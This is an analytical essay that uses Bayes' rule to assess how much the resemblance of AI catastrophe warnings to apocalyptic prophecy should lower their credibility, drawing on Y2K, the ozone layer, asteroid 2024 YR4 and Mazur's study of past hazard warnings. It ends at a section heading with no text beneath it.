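# How much apocalyptic resemblance should count against a catastrophe warning: a Bayesian assessment of AI risk claims

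## The argument from resemblance and the arithmetic of evidence

Researchers, executives and writers have warned for years that artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Critics often reply that people have been announcing the end of the world since at least the first century, and it has not ended. They treat the likeness between an AI warning and a prophecy of doom as a reason to doubt the warning, even for someone who cannot find the mistake in it. The strength of this argument from resemblance depends on how much more often the traits of prophecy appear in false alarms than in warnings of real dangers, a ratio that the argument's defenders rarely try to estimate.

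### How critics make the case

*The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) is a compact version of the argument, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in a century or two but perhaps in twenty years. If people prepare, they will have heaven on earth; otherwise everyone will die, or worse. Most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) have this form, Briggs argues, and they deserve a weight very close to zero because humanity has heard many such claims and so far all of them have been wrong. Surveys of believers would also carry little weight for Briggs, since deferring to believers would have misled people in the earlier cases too. Briggs grants that other people may start from a different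 comparison, and commenters quickly offered some, such as early warnings of a pandemic.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had argued similarly six years earlier, in a talk available as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagines strangers in robes coming to the door and saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if you cannot fault their reasoning after an hour of conversation, you should still notice the robes, the beads and the remote compound. Cegłowski calls this the outside view, which ignores an argument's content and looks at its form and setting. Part of his case is that if clever people can talk you into almost anything, being convinced is poor evidence that they are right. This is sound, but it leaves open how much the robes should count against the prediction. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised the talk in June 2026.

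Scholars of religion had drawn the parallel before either of them. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation within the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people copy their minds into machines and become immortal. All three elements belong to a promise of salvation, not a warning. Some newer complaints are also about optimism. SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, likens the manifesto of the investor and AI enthusiast Marc Andreessen to a creed. So the religious parallel fits the optimists at least as well as the alarmed, although Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, treats the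 two as one phenomenon and sees faith in technology beneath the fear of it.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) argues that AI warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" because they resemble millenarian beliefs, meaning beliefs in a coming upheaval that will remake the world. The essay says most such beliefs share a six-step plot, and it matches each step to AI. The corrupt present corresponds to flawed human bodies, the prophet's warning to predictions of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the time of trials to mass unemployment, the threat to humanity's survival to a system that does not share human values, the higher power that intervenes to the technologists who fix that system, and utopia to an age of abundance. Thelot also points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse.

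The problem is that much else fits the six steps. The essay illustrates the fourth and fifth steps with an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Astronomers who found a real asteroid on course for Earth would give a warning with exactly the same structure.

*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) is more scholarly but has the same difficulty. It compares interviews, posts and books by prominent AI figures with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, and argues that these figures re-enact an old template of prophetic speech, mostly without knowing it, and gain authority from it. The template doesn't separate true warnings from false ones, though the paper's criticism of the AI industry's power doesn't depend on that distinction. The paper likens Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to a seer because he says what he thinks "we'll see" in the coming years, while conceding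 that the phrase is commonplace. It also likens the historian Yuval Noah Harari to Amos because both denied being prophets. If both prophesying and denying that one is a prophet count as resemblance, resemblance can't be used to tell speakers apart.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a secular version of the argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Landau-Taylor considers Christian millenarianism a loose match and turns to a century of predictions that technology would end civilisation: air war in the 1930s, then radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Civilisation has survived, so Landau-Taylor infers that people seem to want such stories more often than real apocalypses occur, and that they lose interest in each one after twenty or thirty years. One can dispute whether all of these were false alarms, since by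 Landau-Taylor's own account engineers and governments dealt with smog and with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The essay still tells readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to reject any argument with a missing step.

Objecting that a warning has missing steps is different from objecting to what it resembles, but the two are easily confused. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes the comparison with a new religion to a single speaker, who complained that people invent mechanisms without evidence. If that is true, the warning itself is flawed, and its likeness to religion adds little to the case against it.

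Of these writers, only Briggs comes close to estimating how large the discount should be. Someone can feel certain that the parallel should make AI warnings less credible and still have no idea whether they should lose a tenth of their credibility or nearly all of it.

### The four apocalyptic features

Nobody can measure a "religious tone", so weighing the resemblance requires traits that a reader could look for in any warning, whoever gives it. The apocalyptic features are four such traits that recur in the critics' descriptions.

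The first is imminence, meaning that the warning places the harm within years or a few decades. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet warns Nineveh that it has forty days left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most influential writers on AI risk, told *The Guardian* in 2024 that the time remaining looked "more like five years than 50 years". Lagerkvist and colleagues quote this remark as an example of the genre.

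Urgency is the claim that people must start acting now, because delay will make action useless or far harder. Paul writes to the Corinthians that now is the day of salvation. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023, "We are not ready," and added that we were not on track to become much readier. Urgency and imminence often occur together, but either can occur alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, argued for urgency without imminence in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argued that if the dangers are easy to avert, we lose very little by starting early, and if they are hard to avert, we lose a great deal by starting late. It added that none of this implies that smarter-than-human AI is close.

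The third feature is that a few people see the danger while most of the public, or most of those in authority, do not. The leaders of the kingdom of Israel told Amos to go home and prophesy in his own country. In the AI case, Cegłowski describes "a few lone heroes" who think it falls to them to save the world. This description fitted 2016 better than it fits the present. Dozens of AI researchers and business leaders signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023, and Landau-Taylor says popular fear of AI has recently become mainstream.

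The last resemblance is a call to act, and the outcome depends on whether people heed it. Jeremiah told the king of Judah that Jerusalem would survive if he surrendered to Babylon. The one-sentence 2023 statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Cegłowski adds that the people who call for action also need money.

Two of these prophets are awkward examples for the critics, because Assyria did destroy Samaria, the capital of Amos's Israel, and Babylon did destroy Jerusalem. Later editors shaped both books, so the books are poor evidence of forecasting skill. A doctor's warning is a clearer example. A doctor who recognises the first patients of a dangerous epidemic will say that it is about to spread, that each day counts, that colleagues are not listening, and that the authorities must close the schools. This warning has all four features because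 of what epidemics are like.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest when written with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 (even odds), 20% to odds of 1/4, and 80% to odds of 4. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

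Call a warning true if the danger was real when someone gave the warning, whether or not the harm followed. Call it a false alarm if the danger was not real, or was far smaller than stated. Write T for "this warning is true" and F for "this warning has a certain feature". Bayes' rule for the probability that a warning with the feature is true reads:

P(T | F) = P(F | T) × P(T) / P(F)

The vertical bar means "given". The same rule holds for false alarms, with "not T" in place of T. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(F), the overall frequency of the feature, and leaves:

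P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)]

Or in words:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that the warning is true before one looks at the feature, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the feature if the warning is true, divided by its probability if the warning is a false alarm. A ratio below 1 counts against the warning, one above 1 counts in its favour, and one of exactly 1 changes nothing. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby explain on the forum LessWrong that one needs to know only how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, not how common it is overall.

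MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) illustrates the rule with a medical test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test is positive for 99% of those who have the disease and 2% of those who don't. The prior odds are 0.005/0.995, about 1 to 199, and the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.02, about 50. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 20% chance of having the disease, up from 0.5% before the test, but still probably doesn't have it.

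Suppose we know nothing yet about a warning and start at even odds that it is true. Suppose also, using illustrative round numbers, that 90% of false alarms and 60% of true warnings have some feature, such as imminence. If this warning has the feature, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. The posterior odds are therefore also 2/3, and the probability that the warning is true falls from 50% to 40%.

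The result is easy to check by counting. Suppose that 100 of 200 past warnings were true and 100 were false, and that the feature appears in 60 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones. Then 150 warnings have the feature, and 60 of those, or 40%, are true.

A critic who looks only at the false alarms sees that nine in ten of them were imminent and concludes that imminence is damning. The conclusion needs the other column as well, and the other column can make almost any difference:

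| False alarms with the feature | True warnings with the feature | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1/10 | 9% |
| 90% | 60% | 2/3 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 3/2 | 60% |
| 30% | 20% | 2/3 | 40% |

The share of false alarms with the feature is the same in the first three rows, but the final probability ranges from 9% to 50%. The last row has the same effect as the second, although the feature is a third as common. A list of failed prophecies, however long, fills in only the false-alarm column, so Thelot's 200 dates cannot give a likelihood ratio without a matching record of real dangers and how people warned about them.

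Critics and defenders both tend to miss that if a feature appears in 90% of false alarms, its absence is informative, because few false alarms lack it. Of the 200 warnings in the example, 50 lack the feature, and 40 of those are true. The feature's absence therefore raises the probability that a warning is true from 50% to 80%, while its presence lowers it only to 40%. On these numbers, someone who warned of a distant danger and asked for nothing would deserve much more credence, while someone who warned of a near one would deserve slightly less.

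MIRI explains the principle behind the likelihood ratio without algebra, saying that a useful argument works better in worlds where its conclusion is true than in worlds where it is false. A clown is as easy to mock for saying that 2+2=4 as for saying that 2+2=5, so the mockery is no evidence about the sum. Showing that a claim implies 0=1, however, works only against the clown who says 5. MIRI also observes that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick. It still accepts that looking cranky is some evidence against an idea, but holds that this evidence loses most of its force once one has heard the arguments. The two sides therefore agree that resemblance counts against a claim and disagree about how much.

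Some criticisms sound like the argument from resemblance but have a different effect on the probability of catastrophe. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces belief in transcendently intelligent machines to the pervasive influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Landau-Taylor attributes the supply of doom stories to a constant popular demand for them. Suppose that both are right, and that a culture like ours would produce warnings about AI whether or not AI was dangerous. Then the existence of the warnings is about equally probable either way, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and hearing a warning should leave people about as worried as they were before. To lower the probability of catastrophe, a critic needs to show that the warnings have a trait that is more common among false alarms than among true warnings.

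### Where the resemblance enters the calculation

Resemblance to past apocalyptic warnings can affect the assessment through a likelihood ratio, as in the worked example, or through the prior odds. The usual way to set the prior odds is to pick a group of similar past cases, the reference class, and start from the share of warnings in it that were true, the base rate. A critic who says that AI warnings belong with prophecies of the end of the world is choosing a reference class, while one who says that imminence is a bad sign is making a claim about a likelihood ratio.

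Briggs's near-zero weight has to come from the reference class. For a feature to lower a warning's probability from 50% to 1%, its likelihood ratio would have to be 1/99. Even if every false alarm had the feature, only about one true warning in a hundred could have it. That is hard to believe of imminence or calls to act, since doctors and engineers use both when they warn of real dangers. But a class in which every past claim failed gives a tiny prior without further analysis of features.

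A very low prior also takes strong evidence to overcome. *Bayesian Updating* (2014), from the same MIT course, gives another example, Marfan syndrome, which affects one person in 15,000. At least one of certain eye features appears in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 10. A person with such a feature still has only about a one in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome. Similarly, if one prophecy-like claim in 200 were true, the case for AI risk would need evidence 199 times likelier in a dangerous world than in a safe one to reach even odds. This is the critics' strongest argument, because it lets them grant that the arguments for AI risk are good and still consider the danger improbable.

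A base rate of exactly zero would make the prior odds zero, and no evidence could then raise them, which is absurd for an event that physics allows. An unbroken run of failed warnings therefore has to translate into a small positive number. The result also depends on the choice of reference class, which can matter far more than any feature of the warning. Moving from a class where one warning in 200 is true to a class where half are true multiplies the prior odds by 199, while the feature in the worked example multiplied them by 2/3.

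MIRI objects that the whole procedure goes wrong in every unprecedented case. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have doubted him because almost nobody in history could credibly say so, and would have been wrong. The objection works against a person who stops at the base rate, but not against one who starts there and then multiplies by the strength of the evidence, which in Borlaug's case would have included his wheat.

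Counting the resemblance in both the base rate and the likelihood ratio is an error. Of the 200 warnings, 150 have the feature. Someone who restricts the reference class to those 150 because they resemble the new case gets a base rate of 40%, which already accounts for the feature. Multiplying the odds by the feature's original likelihood ratio of 2/3 then gives odds of 4/9, or a probability of 31%, even though 40% of the warnings in that class were true. Every warning in the class has the feature, whether true or false, so the feature's likelihood ratio there is 1.

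## Deciding which past warnings were true

A likelihood ratio compares true warnings with false alarms, so estimating one requires sorting past warnings into those two groups. The obvious test, whether the predicted catastrophe happened, errs in a predictable direction and can make apocalyptic features seem to count more against a warning than they should.

### A real danger and a realised one

In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh believe the prophet and repent, and God spares the city. Within the story, the danger was real and the warning worked. Anyone who judged the warning by whether Nineveh fell would count it as a failed prophecy.

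A warning counts as true if the danger was real, even if the harm never followed, because whether harm follows also depends on luck and on how people respond. Resemblance to prophecy is relevant only to whether the danger was real. Critics give no reason to think that a real danger does less harm because the warning about it sounded prophetic.

Scoring by outcome distorts the evidence from calls to act most of all, because a warning that succeeds in preventing harm is counted as false. Suppose that 100 past warnings concerned real dangers and 100 were false alarms, and that 80 in each group called for action. Calls to act are equally common in both groups, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Now suppose that people heeded 40 of the 80 calls about real dangers and prevented the harm. Someone who scores by outcome will count only 60 warnings as true, 40 of them with calls to act (67%), and 140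 as false, 120 of them with calls to act (86%). The likelihood ratio falls to 0.78, so a call to act now counts against a warning even though it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The base rate of true warnings also falls, from 50% to 30%.

The probability of the catastrophe itself is the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the probability that a real danger of that kind does its harm despite whatever people do about it.

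### Warnings that state a probability

Some forecasters say only that a catastrophe might happen, and give a probability. If ten warnings each correctly give a 10% chance, we should expect about one disaster. The other nine warnings will look like false alarms to anyone who checks only outcomes. If the dangers are independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the ten disasters happens. It takes at least 29 such warnings for the chance of no disasters to fall below 5%.

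A single outcome without disaster is only weak evidence against a warning that put the chance of disaster at 10%. If the warning was sound, the chance of no disaster was 90%, and if there was no danger, it was 100%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, which lowers the probability that the warning was sound from 50% to 47%. The same outcome refutes a prophet who was certain of disaster. This is fair to careful forecasters, but it also makes it hard to prove people wrong when they say that something "could" happen and never say how likely it is.

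The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a good test case. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region. The European Space Agency's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 2.8% on 18 February 2025, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 3.1% for the same day, the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. After another night of observations, NASA's estimate fell to 1.5%, and further data lowered it to 0.28% and then 0.004%. By 25 February, the European Space Agency's estimate was 0.001%.

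This rise and fall is normal for such estimates and doesn't indicate a blunder. If the asteroid could be in any of 32 equally likely places on the date in question, and Earth is in one of them, the chance of impact is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Observations that rule out half the places either raise the chance to 1 in 16 or reduce it to zero. The estimate climbs while Earth remains among the possible places, and then it usually collapses. At the peak, SpaceDaily (2025) quoted an expert who expected the number to edge up and then drop rapidly to zero. That expectation was consistent with the 3.1% estimate, which meant that the number would end at zero about 97 times in 100.

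The estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon on that date also rose, from 1.7% in February 2025 to 4.3%, and then fell after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. NASA (2026) now expects it to pass 21,200 km from the lunar surface. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the updated orbit calculation also rules out any collision with Earth for the next 100 years.

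A workable test for a warning that states a probability is whether the evidence available at the time supported the number. By this test the February 2025 asteroid warning was true, since two agencies reached nearly the same number. No harm followed, even though nobody did anything to the asteroid. It was always going to miss, so in one sense there was never any danger. But if a danger were real only when it did harm or somebody stopped it, every forecaster who gave a 3% chance would be wrong about 97% of the time.

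### Catastrophes that people averted

When people act on a warning and the harm does not occur, it is hard to tell whether they prevented it or it was never coming. An asteroid warning is much easier to check, because new observations can settle the asteroid's path without any intervention. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrates the problem with a parable in *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000). A German town pays a fortune to rat preventers before the year 1000, sees no rats, and summons the preventers to account for the money.

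The ozone layer is the easier of the two famous cases to judge, because the evidence came before the remedy could work. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy some of the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 measurements from research aircraft showed that ozone there was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest. That same year, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the gases. Scientists had measured the ozone loss while the gases were still accumulating, so the warning was true even though the worst harm never came.

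The Y2K computer fault is harder to score. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Some people expected billing errors, and others expected the end of civilisation. Repairs cost perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide, and very little went wrong.

The economist John Quiggin had doubted the Y2K scare in print before 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) argues that most of the money was wasted, and that the best evidence comes from those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and British advisers told travellers to avoid the country around New Year, but nothing much happened there. In the United States, more than half of the small businesses with some exposure, as many as 1.5 million employers, planned to ignore the problem, according to an October 1999 survey in The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K*.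 Small firms reported few failures afterwards. Quiggin also points to the timing of failures. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of them to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by Gartner's ratio there should have been none in 2000 either.

The most useful evidence comes from people who checked before the outcome was known. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%. The university then checked the systems of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, including medical and engineering laboratories. On 11 December 1999, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the faults found so far would have seriously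 harmed the university's operations if ignored until January. He still thought that a large bank might fail, but he seemed less worried about chaos. That fear had partly led him to buy a country house with a well in 1996, and he now wasn't sure he would bother to repair the well, which had broken.

But engineers did find faults. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Y2K services internationally for the consultancy Deloitte, lists dozens in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He reports that in mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Another fault, if left uncorrected, would have prevented Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing. Some faults were not caught in time. Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from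 tests for the risk of Down's syndrome.

Thomas also gives figures that weaken the comparison with Italy, because they show that it was not an untreated control group. Italy spent an estimated $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Countries that started late paid less because the tools had improved, and the cost of repairing a line of code had fallen from a dollar or two to a few cents. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) adds that multinational companies fixed their sites abroad and that many organisations set their clocks back. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that places that ignored the fault depended less on technology. Quiggin replies that Italy had many computers, and that if it could benefit from other countries' repairs, Australia should have done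 the same.

Most of these witnesses had a stake in the answer. Thomas had sold repairs, the committee had urged people to make them, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that they were unnecessary. No government carried out a serious evaluation, and in Quiggin, in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, the author finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind. Still, the evidence is good enough to judge some of the claims separately:

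| Claim about Y2K | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some large systems that depend on dates will fail unless engineers repair them | True | Engineers found the faults in tests, and a few caused failures after the date |
| Small firms that do nothing will suffer badly | False alarm | Cambridge found no serious faults, and firms that did nothing reported few |
| Two or three in every hundred embedded chips (processors built into machinery) will fail | False alarm | Testing in late 1999 predicted 0.001%, at least 2,000 times fewer |
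| Countries that start late will face serious disruption | Doubtful | They escaped, but they also made late and cheap repairs |
| Civilisation will collapse | False alarm | Nothing close to it happened, even where preparation was poor |

We still don't know how much of the spending was necessary. Italy avoided disaster while spending half as much per line as the United States, which suggests that much of the total was unnecessary.

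The Senate committee defended the effort by arguing that the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 made the threat look real. That is a reasonable defence of the spending, but the claim that 2% of chips would fail was still wrong. It was a claim about how many chips would fail, unlike an astronomer's forecast of a 3% chance of impact, which allows for a miss.

As the table shows, one fault can produce true warnings and apocalyptic false alarms at the same time. Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999) quotes the same committee, which in March 1999 dismissed talk of "the death of civilization" but insisted that serious disruption would follow without more work. Meanwhile, Christian survivalists were predicting that collapse. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell equipment and some because they thought they had to exaggerate to get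 attention. Critics and defenders of catastrophe warnings can therefore both cite Y2K, and each will be right about some of the people who gave the warnings.

### Warnings with no date, or a date still to come

The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI gives neither a date nor a probability, so a year without catastrophe cannot refute it. Other warnings have dates that have not arrived, so nobody can yet judge them by their outcomes. Timers in some Unix computers, for example, will roll over in 2038, much as two-digit years did in 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem expected no widespread trouble from the 2038 rollover, and a programmer who replied to Quiggin was already modifying machines to prevent it. When 2038 comes, people may well repeat the argument about Y2K.

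Critics often count pending warnings as failures. Landau-Taylor's list of technological dooms that civilisation has survived includes global warming, whose predicted harms lie partly in the future. A quiet interval is stronger evidence against a dated warning when more of the period has passed. Suppose someone warns that, if nobody acts, disaster is certain within 50 years and equally likely in each year. After ten quiet years in which nobody has acted, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, and someone who began at even odds should put the probability that the warning is true at 44%. After forty such years, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability is 17%.

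Leaving out every unsettled case overstates the share of warnings that were true, because a warning without a date can be confirmed but has no deadline after which it counts as false. Suppose ten people each warned in 1990 that a different disaster would strike "one day", that five of the dangers were real, and that three of those have struck so far. Counting only the settled cases gives three true warnings and no false alarms, for a base rate of 100%. Counting every disaster that hasn't struck as a false alarm gives 30%, although the correct rate is 50%.

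A better rule is to take every warning whose deadline has passed, including any that came true early. An undated warning needs an assumed deadline, say 30 years after it was made, which the scorer must choose before looking up what happened. A second assumed deadline is worth trying, to see whether the answer changes. Direct evidence of the danger can also settle a case before its deadline, as the Antarctic measurements did for ozone.

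### Who picks the examples

Judging past warnings correctly is of little use if somebody chose them to make a point. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this problem in an Astral Codex Ten essay about what he calls the "coffeepocalypse". Someone had written an online thread about how people once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless, and offered this as a reason not to fear AI. Alexander compares this to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too.

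Alexander then tries to find a version of the argument that works. The coffee story may be meant to remind people of other scares that came to nothing, but people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin until each had done great harm. He argues that drawing a general rule from a few remembered scares would require showing that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers. He places that task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and admits that insisting on it would eliminate most public debate.

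Or perhaps the coffee story is one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander's answer then depends on how the story was found. Suppose a hundred things matter in a war, and someone reports that Russia has good tanks. If the speaker came across this by chance, you learn a little about who will win. If the speaker was searching for facts in Russia's favour, you learn only that Russia is ahead in at least one of the hundred.

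Suppose 90% of warnings were false alarms in one possible history and 10% were in another. A warning drawn at random is nine times as likely to be a false alarm in the first history as in the second, so a single randomly drawn false alarm favors the first with a likelihood ratio of 9. But an advocate who can search a hundred warnings for an example would almost certainly find a false alarm in either history. The likelihood ratio is then almost exactly 1, so the example is almost no evidence for one history over the other, however vividly the advocate tells it.

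Alexander applies the same test to his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander used to think this story was a helpful warning against being sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now concedes that it has the same flaw as the coffee story. It shows that experts have wrongly called something impossible at least once, which almost nobody denies, and it leaves out everything experts rightly called impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

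His proposed count should be amended to include an ignored danger only if somebody warned of it, because the question here is how often warnings are true. Leaded petrol qualifies, because the physician Alice Hamilton spoke out against it in 1925. A danger that nobody foresaw is a reason to look harder for dangers, but it is not evidence that people who raise alarms tend to be right. One reader, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, raises a related objection to Alexander's examples of mass death that came true, saying that someone they know would reply that nobody predicted the Black Death, the Second World War or AIDS far enough ahead to count. Another reader defends a narrower rule, that most threats from people who stand to gain from your belief come to nothing. That may be so, but checking it would require the same kind of count, limited to warnings from people who stood to gain by being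 believed.

The coffee scare may not belong among the false alarms, because from a king's point of view the warning was accurate. The rulers in the story feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

A list of past warnings can be biased even if everyone involved was honest. Anderson complained in 1999 that his early warnings had received massive coverage, while journalists found his later reassurance boring. Anyone who reconstructs the debate from newspapers will therefore find the alarm more easily than its withdrawal. Failures also go unrecorded. Companies had no incentive to report theirs, and the Senate committee found that 32 countries officially declared no Y2K incidents, although there were reliable news reports of incidents in many of them. The choice of source also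 biases the list, because inquiries after disasters mostly turn up warnings that were right, while lists of failed prophecies include only those that were wrong. Every list also omits disasters that would have left no observers.

### A scoring procedure

The first step is to settle the list of warnings before looking at outcomes. The rule for inclusion should refer only to the warning itself. For example, it could include every front-page warning in three named newspapers between 1950 and 1990 of a danger that could kill 10,000 people. Allan Mazur, and separately Hansen and colleagues, have assembled datasets of past hazard warnings. Each entry should be a specific claim, as in the Y2K table, and repeated claims about one danger should together count as one. If a sect sets five dates for the same apocalypse, the five failures should count as one because they are not independent.

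Different people should code each warning's features and its outcome. Someone who knows that a warning proved false may find its language shriller than it was, so whoever judges whether it was urgent should read the original text without knowing what happened next. This is hard with famous cases such as the millennium bug, which anyone will recognise, so obscure warnings are more useful. Written definitions also help. Two people should code each text separately and publish how often they disagree.

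Doubtful cases should be counted separately. Imagine 40 warnings, of which 12 were true, 20 were false alarms and 8 are doubtful because people acted and the harm did not occur. The base rate is between 30% and 50%, depending on how the doubtful cases are classified. Now suppose that 9 of the 12 true warnings, 15 of the 20 false alarms and all 8 doubtful ones called for action. Without the doubtful cases, the likelihood ratio for calls to act is exactly 1. It rises to 1.13 if all eight were true and drops to 0.91 if all eight were false, so we could not tell from this record whether a call to act counts for or against a warning.

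## What studies of past hazard warnings found

Only a handful of researchers have judged a list of past warnings case by case. One study found a little over half of its warnings valid, another confirmed only four of 88 suspected false alarms, and a third found no accurate warnings. The results differ mostly because the researchers chose their cases differently and disagreed about what counts as a false alarm.

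### Thirty-one controversies about technology and health

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closest to making the count that a likelihood ratio requires. In the book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies such as fluoridation, DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons testing. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a Resources for the Future page for a talk about the book, also lists asbestos, thalidomide and monosodium glutamate.

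Mazur chose old cases so that scientists would have had decades to settle the facts. The cases came from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, and by Mazur's time the verdict on many of them had changed, according to Resources' review, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. A warning counted as valid if the hazard was real, which is roughly what this report means by a true warning. The 58% figure is a possible base rate for anyone who thinks AI warnings belong in the same class as these.

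The 31 cases are not a random sample. Lawless's team first identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public, which excluded any warning that the press ignored. They then picked 45 for detailed study. They meant these to be representative but followed no strict criteria, and they left out transport accidents, industrial fires and dangers at work.

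Mazur then asked whether valid warnings had looked different from the start. The clearest sign was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at established institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Their odds of being true were therefore also more than twice as high, which sets a minimum for the strength of this evidence. If the two kinds made up all 31 cases, the scientists' warnings must have been true more than 58% of the time, and their odds of being true were at least about 3.4 times those of the other warnings.

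Some of the difference between sources could come from calls to act, though, and some from the quality of the evidence. Officials and campaigners usually want someone to act, while a research paper often just reports a result.

Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to prove correct than warnings that came while other health threats were in the news. *Resources* gives only the direction of this result, so we know only that the likelihood ratio for a warning raised amid other scares was below 1. Perhaps editors and readers ask for less evidence soon after another scare.

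DDT did harm wildlife, but Rachel Carson's warning about it would have looked doubtful on both counts. Carson had some scientific training but wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist and citizen, and the book appeared soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. With 31 cases and several signs to test, some patterns would also probably appear by chance.

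Resources quotes Mazur's finding that warnings were "no more or less likely to be valid" when their sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to promote them. The likelihood ratio for hype was therefore about 1. This result bears more directly on the argument from resemblance than any other in Mazur's book, because much of what critics dislike about AI warnings is their insistent tone.

But 31 cases are too few to establish a ratio of 1 with much precision. Suppose 9 of the 18 valid warnings and 6 of the 13 mistaken ones got this extra promotion. The ratio is then 1.08, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. Learning that a warning was hyped could halve or double the odds that it is true, and the effect could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

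### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

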